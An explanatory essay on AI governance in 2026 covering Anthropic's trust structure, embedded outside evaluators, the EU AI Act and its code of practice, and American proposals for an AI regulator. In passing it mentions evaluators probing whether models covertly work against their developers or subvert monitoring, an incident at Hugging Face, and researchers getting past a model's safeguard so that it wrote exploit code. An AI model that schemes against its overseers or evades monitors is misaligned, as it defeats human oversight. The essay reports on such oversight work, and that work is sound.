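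The example shows why a single company may be reluctant to bind itself. It also shows a drawback of the 2026 policy, which doesn't require Anthropic to stop when a rival is close, even though that is when the company is most likely to be tempted to cut corners. The example assumes that the rival would ignore the pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies often copy each other's good practices, partly because they compete for staff who care about them. If he is right, a long pause might persuade others to slow down too, but nobody has tested this with a measure that requires as much sacrifice.

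Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on the company's own beliefs rather than a test. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

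Anthropic treated the choice of its directors as a legal problem and asked corporate lawyers, including a Yale professor, to help solve it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company is today, but its founders added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares themselves, but the trust holds a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors. In 2025, for example, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Their share of the board was meant to grow in stages, from one director in five to a majority within four years. The trustees also choose their own successors.

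Ordinary shareholders can dismiss directors who put safety ahead of profits. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board, so they can protect such directors, and they gain nothing if the share price rises. Most members of OpenAI's foundation board also sit on the company's board, but most of Anthropic's trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board.

However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe, and they made the required majority rise as the trustees gained more power. They reasoned that an untested arrangement might need repair, and that this would become less likely with experience. They had thought about how the institution might go wrong, apparently more thoroughly than OpenAI's founders had. But the failsafe also lets investors remove a restraint that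 costs them money.

Anthropic's shareholders may soon change. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has confidentially filed a draft document for a possible public listing. Thousands of new investors might find it hard to act together against the trustees. They might also care more about profits than Anthropic's early investors do.

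The power of Anthropic's trustees is also indirect. They can elect directors, the directors can replace the chief executive, and the chief executive can order a pause. At each step employees could object and leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. The trustees have not yet had a public conflict with management, so nobody knows whether their legal power would be effective in one.

### Why outsiders wanted to work inside

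A trustee or director can act only on what the company reveals. OpenAI let outside researchers test early versions of its models from GPT-4 onward, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that such evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

More time with a finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the failure at Hugging Face because the failure arose much earlier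 in development.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from another organisation spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating that incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often incomplete or wrong.

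In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His quick reply is some evidence for Amodei's theory that companies copy each other.

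### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower assignments.

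| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
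| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and test its monitoring | Works within one selected run for the first assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

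The technical tasks are serious. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewards models for subverting control, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complaining that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Such access could matter because even an engineer who can design a good test for a known danger may learn about an unknown one only from what employees say to each other.

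Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its agreement with OpenAI, which includes rules on conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. If an approved engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor was switched off during training, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The paper describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

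OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Both companies have secrets to protect, since a rival or a foreign government could use details of how they train their models. Even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see everything that some employees can.

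Three employees who had worked on safety at OpenAI before the company dismissed them later said they feared it was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise".

### Who chooses the evaluators, and what they can do

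Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine. Few organisations have the expertise, and the AI companies choose among them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with.

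Control over publication is another test of independence. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but less so when it would embarrass the company just before a release.

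METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but neither company has given an evaluator the power to stop a model's training or release. Publicity may be enough if staff, customers or a safety committee respond to it. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot replace them. He now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and he wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

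## The EU's AI law and its expert-written code

The European Union chose legislation years before Amodei asked for it. Officials, lawyers and politicians wrote its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, and left much of the detail for computer scientists and others to work out afterwards. At Asilomar, by contrast, the biologists wrote the rules first and a government agency then adopted them.

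### The draft of 2021

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. A group of 52 experts, including computer scientists, had advised the Commission from 2018 to 2020. But its officials modelled the draft on European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against a list of requirements before selling it. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as product-safety law.

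The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and classed others as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, marking exams and judging loan applications. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to keep records, manage risks and make human oversight possible. Most other systems would face light duties or none.

This works well when the harm comes from how a system is used. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate whether it is a neural network or a simple formula, and a legislator can decide that applicants deserve protection without knowing which. The EU still legislates this way. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

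Sorting by use worked badly for language models, because the same model can mark an exam, rank applicants and write software. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so the officials could have known about such models, but their draft had no rules for them. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on a large company's model would have had to account for training data it had never seen, while the company that chose the data might have had no duties.

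The draft also required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that no large data set meets. A data scientist would probably have objected on first reading. Negotiators later qualified the requirement by adding "to the best extent possible".

National governments had started drafting a clause on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had left most of the details for later. The European Parliament added its own rules in 2023. That November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. In December the negotiators agreed on a short list of binding duties, with a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them.

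Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model carries "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its advanced capabilities could cause harm across the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

### Counting operations

The negotiators chose to identify models with systemic risk by the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the negotiators set this figure to cover the most advanced models. Training one then cost tens of millions of euros.

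For most language models, a developer can estimate the figure as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is just above the threshold.

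The threshold is convenient because a company can calculate this number before training starts. Tests of what the model can do come later, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as engineers find more efficient methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a company could then match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁴.

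DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet its developer reported results close to those of leading American models. The count also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, although using more can improve the answers. As companies spend more on training, the threshold also covers models that are no longer among the most advanced.

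The negotiators expected some of this. According to the European Commission, it can change the threshold or add others, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on the model's capabilities, number of users or access to tools. A company above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. Changing the figure does not require a new law, though Parliament or the member governments can block the change. The negotiators needed a lawyer to create this procedure, though an engineer could have warned them that the figure would go out of date.

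### The standards that came late

The rules for high-risk uses depended on a different group of experts. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, for example, but does not explain how to measure accuracy. Europe's standards bodies, whose committees include many engineers from industry, were supposed to write the tests. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume it has met the corresponding duty. Without a standard to follow, the company has to persuade them that its own method is good enough.

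The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and expected them within about two years. They were not ready in time for companies to prepare for the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

The engineers were slow partly because the Act had given them questions that weren't technical. They can measure whether a recruitment tool rejects women more often than men, but somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar qualifications. Reuel and her colleagues had pointed out that researchers disagree about the definition of fairness. The legislators had left a political choice to a standards committee. Corporate Europe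 Observatory, a campaign group, found that more than half the main committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

Companies would have to wait even longer for standards on general-purpose models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives August 2027 as the earliest likely date. The code of practice was meant to serve in their place until then.

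### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Their biographies appear in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024). About seven were computer scientists or engineers, four were policy specialists and two were law professors. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, led the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, who had spent ten years in the European Parliament, led the group on how companies manage risk.

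Some of the 13 knew both fields. Nitarshan Rajkumar was studying for a doctorate in AI at Cambridge and had also advised a British minister and helped to found Britain's AI Safety Institute. Reuel, one of the researchers who had warned governments about unworkable rules, became a vice-chair and had to help write the code.

Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that three members of the European Parliament, from different parties, had asked how the Commission chose the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate code so quickly. The Act allowed nine months for the work. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations attended the first online meeting, in September 2024. They could comment on each draft, but the chairs decided what to write and, unlike an IETF working group, did not need rough consensus.

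| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Set out goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Reorganised the text around commitments, added examples of performance indicators and paid more attention to companies' size |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Dropped the indicators and set 2 general commitments and 16 on systemic risk |
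| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Split the text into three chapters and reduced the 16 commitments on systemic risk to 10 |

The chairs received 354 written comments on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). It is hard to trace particular changes to particular comments, but over successive drafts the text became simpler and gave companies more room to choose their own methods. The list of risks every company must examine also became shorter. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination, but by the third draft the chairs had moved it to a list of examples for companies to consider.

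### What the safety chapter requires

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Nine of the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter, which applies only to companies whose models have systemic risk. Both law professors worked on the copyright chapter instead.

Before releasing such a model, a company has to identify its risks, test it, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be. It must always examine whether the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction, enable large cyberattacks, or manipulate large numbers of people or important decision-makers, and whether humans could lose control of it. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

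To judge what is acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers of capability for each of these risks. Suppose one tier is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and the model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts. The testers may not have found the best way to prompt it, and people may later give it better tools. The Code therefore requires a safety margin, so the company might have to apply the safeguards for that tier even though the model usually fails.

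The chapter also makes the Act's vague terms more precise. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example. Under the Code, a company must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A security engineer can test a system against that description. The Code also suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and gives testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

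Other provisions draw more on knowledge of organisations. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, because that person would have a reason to approve a profitable release. The company must not punish employees who report dangers to the authorities.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days if the model disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If a company learned on a Monday that its agents had broken into another company's systems, it would have to report by Saturday. The Code gives a company longer to report a death than a cyberattack, possibly because an attack may still be spreading.

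The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the company must give the AI Office its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. But it has signed the Code, so it is still committed to not proceeding with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable by its own criteria.

### Who signed and who objected

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

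Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Other companies mostly complained about the timing. Airbus, ASML and Mistral were among dozens of European firms that asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. Companies had reason to complain, because the final Code had been due in May, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* notes, but came out only about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. Meta's objection is partly right, since the Code is much more detailed than the Act, but the Act was designed to leave that detail to a code and allowed Meta to use its own methods instead.

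Campaign groups thought the AI developers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) confirms that they had separate workshops with the chairs. According to the Commission, the AI Office had chosen chairs with no financial interests in the matter, which protected the Code from one kind of capture. But the chairs still depended on the developers for much of their information about how the models worked.

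Some members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected when the chairs made assessing discrimination optional. Authors' and musicians' groups said that the copyright chapter did not protect their work. The change on discrimination may have been a concession to industry, but there is also a legal argument for it, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler recruitment software can discriminate too.

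### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The AI Office needs technical staff who can tell whether a company's reasons are sound. In 2024 the Commission planned for about 140 employees, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. Some of them promote European AI instead of regulating it, so the office has a milder form of the conflict that the US Atomic Energy Commission had. It also competes for engineers with companies that can pay much more. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

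A separate scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk or should count as having systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to help evaluate a model. Like the ozone treaty's panels, it cannot give orders, so if the office ignores a warning, the experts can only try to persuade someone else.

### Enforcement since August 2026

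Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models and restricting their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore have to pay €1.5 billion. But developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

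The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A separate set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluation went to companies that the Commission did not name. Most of the requests may therefore have had little to do with the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, even though news reports linked the two.

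On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026), which would make it less dependent on the companies' own results. In July, it fined Google €890 million under another digital law, so companies have reason to take its threats seriously.

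Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that officials were still reviewing the replies in October and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the EU had adequate tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control and that its rules covered a model's whole life cycle. Her claim has not yet been seriously tested. The attack on Hugging Face happened before any customer could buy the model involved, so a recall would not have stopped it. The duties to assess risks during development are more relevant, but it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company uses only internally and never offers in Europe.

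### What the mix of authors improved

The Code is a better technical document than the officials' 2021 draft. The draft required error-free data, while the chairs of the Code described an attacker that engineers could plan for. But the chairs had about four more years of experience and could borrow from what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading companies' existing commitments and practices. The tiers of capability, for instance, closely resemble the thresholds that Anthropic adopted in 2023. Officials who consulted the same companies in 2025 might have produced some of the same provisions.

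The chairs also worked faster than the standards committees, which had plenty of engineers. The chairs finished about eleven months after the Act came into force, two months late. Their task was narrower, and they could settle disagreements themselves. They also had a reason to hurry. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission could write its own rules if no adequate code was ready in time. Legislators had put that power into the Act before any of the chairs were appointed.

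The mixed group did not settle how much risk the public should accept from an advanced model. The legislators had left this open, and the chairs let the companies decide. If the AI Office rejects a company's answer, its officials will have to decide what level of risk is acceptable or leave that decision to a court.

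## The American dispute over an AI regulator in 2026

The AI Act sets out when the European Commission may take an AI model off the market. The American government had no comparable law in June 2026, when it issued an order that cut off all users' access to two of the world's most capable models.

### The June order

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone that night, probably because it could not quickly tell which customers were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed to check their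 users' nationality.

The department used export controls, which officials had developed mainly for physical goods. TechCentral traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers simply asked the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The model found weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. Government testers could have checked this by giving those models the same program. But officials would still have had to decide whether a danger already present in other models was a reason to leave Fable 5 on sale.

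The government had not published the order, so the public knew of it mainly from Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. Anthropic negotiated for about two and a half weeks before it could restore access. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to give its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after more talks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes both episodes and quotes Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, calling the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call".

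Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the government's power to block releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Dario Amodei had asked for such a law on 10 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Two days later, the government used a version of that power without the law. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis published their own proposals in July.

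### Amodei's aviation agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should regulate advanced models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Amodei writes that he previously supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them.

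Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's law, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Like the EU's threshold, this one would miss DeepSeek-V3, and Anthropic concedes that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

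Some of the options the framework gives legislators are much milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's main option, a company could release a model first, and the agency could act only if it found one of four listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator with a conflict of interest.

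An outside evaluator might find a model safe while the agency's own biologists think it could help someone make a dangerous virus. If legislators adopted a limit that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its biologists' opinion. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, was biased, or had too little time or access. Under another option, it would also have to persuade a court instead of issuing an order itself.

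These limits would protect companies from another order like the one in June, and from officials who want to punish a company for its politics. But they would also make the evaluator's judgement decisive, so companies would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Amodei trained as a physicist, but his company's framework covers courts, conflicts of interest and state law in as much detail as tests.

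Government certifiers would still depend on company engineers. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Altman's international forum

Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States in a Financial Times article of 1 July, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. His models for the forum included the international rules for aviation and finance and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

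Altman had used the atomic comparison before. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems, with authority to inspect them, require audits and restrict their use. The 2026 proposal relies more on rewards, offering members access to advanced AI. The ozone treaty's trade rules similarly rewarded members, whereas the atomic board of 1946 had no good answer when asked why a rival power should join. Access to advanced AI would probably attract a country that cannot build such models, but China can build its own.

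Enforcement would be difficult even among members. SiliconANGLE notes that outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant. Quartz made a related objection to the 2023 plan, pointing out that North Korea had expelled the atomic agency's inspectors.

Altman also wrote, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". In June his company's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under OpenAI's plan, companies would have to let CAISI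 evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a private organisation under federal oversight, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would initially volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell access to it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

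He is most precise about the testing. A model would count as "frontier-class" if it scored highly enough on certain tests, however much computation its developer had used. The rules would therefore cover an efficient model that Anthropic's threshold would miss, but a company would not know whether they applied until it had trained the model. The body would revise the tests perhaps every three months. It would write them with the companies' help at first, and later develop secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass.

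Hassabis is much vaguer about who would control the body. Axios reports that he wants a majority of independent board members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In his essay, he promises only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Turing Award winners are also not necessarily independent. John Hennessy, who shared the award for 2017, became chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, the following year.

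Near the end of the essay, Hassabis writes that questions about the future economy and society's values "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". He does not apply this principle to the standards body, though its board would have to decide how much risk would justify keeping a useful model off the market.

The table puts the three proposals through the choices that every designer of a regulator has to make.

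| Choice | Amodei's agency | Altman's forum | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prevent catastrophic harm from four listed risks | Set standards, analyse risks and spread access to AI | Test for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception |
| Powers | Fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | Offer the technology to those who follow the rules | Voluntary tests at first, then a compulsory pass |
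| Membership and staff | A government agency, with official or licensed private evaluators | Governments, independent technical experts and others | Independent experts, industry, government and open-source developers |
| Funding | Public or pooled money for evaluators | No details reported | Mostly the industry |
| Accountability | Courts can review its decisions | No details reported | Federal oversight |
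| Changing the rules | Reviews at least once a year which companies are covered | No details reported | The body updates its own tests, perhaps quarterly |

All three men's plans focus on the period around a model's release, so, like an EU recall, they would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's framework goes furthest here because it would also require companies to report on the riskiest models they use internally.

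### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit self-regulatory organisation. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for most of its work.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to give customers a clearer warning about a risky type of fund. Its staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes the draft, invites comments and decides whether it is consistent with securities law. Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check whether firms are giving the warning. If a firm isn't giving it, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

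The SEC's oversight of FINRA matters legally as well as politically. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body cannot exercise government power unsupervised. An AI standards body that kept a model off the American market might face the same challenge unless a government agency could review its decision first. An engineer who didn't know this could design excellent tests and still have a court stop the body from enforcing the results.

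### What an AI version would lack

Membership in Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first. He told Axios that companies would want the "prestige" of having a model important enough to test. That might attract companies that expected good results, but those that expected bad results could stay away until Congress made the tests compulsory.

A self-regulatory organisation for AI would need a government supervisor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body that reported to the SEC could be reasonable. They cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation, but it would need to hire people who could tell whether a test of an AI model was sound.

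The industry is also much smaller than the brokerage business. Khan counts roughly five leading AI developers in the United States. If they split the body's budget equally, each would pay a fifth of it, and if one left while membership was voluntary, the body could have to lay off staff. FINRA depends far less on any single broker.

A FINRA examiner can usually check a firm's records against a written rule, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that models soon reach the top scores on many tests, that testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and that a developer may change a model after it passes.

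The tests could also produce military secrets, such as a method for breaking into a power grid. The body would have early access to every leading company's models, which would make it a valuable target for foreign spies. If the intelligence agencies took over to protect it, outsiders would find it harder to check its work.

### Capture and the replies to it

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid agencies to rate their bonds, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a lenient one. FINRA guards against this kind of pressure by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. But the public members may gradually acquire ties to the industry, a problem the three writers call "composition drift".

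Hassabis replies that the body needs a lot of money to hire first-rate staff and buy enough computing power. His critics would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would allow only money from outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" means. This division is sensible because a company gains little by paying for a computer that everyone uses and could gain a lot by influencing the definition. But it depends on outside money, and Congress has given CAISI very little.

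The companies' critics also fear that regulation would keep out smaller rivals, as Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fell below the frontier, and Anthropic would exempt companies below its financial thresholds. OpenAI promises not to lock today's industry structure into law, but Khan objects that its testing and audit requirements could still burden a start-up just as it became a serious competitor.

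A $5 million evaluation would cost a company that spends $1 billion on research half of one per cent of that budget. A 30-day delay might cost it far more, but the other large companies would face the same delay. The companies' influence over the content of the tests is probably a greater danger, because they know the most about their own models. To limit that influence, Khan would rely on the usual legal requirement that federal agencies publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain their decision, which would make it harder for a company to change a test privately.

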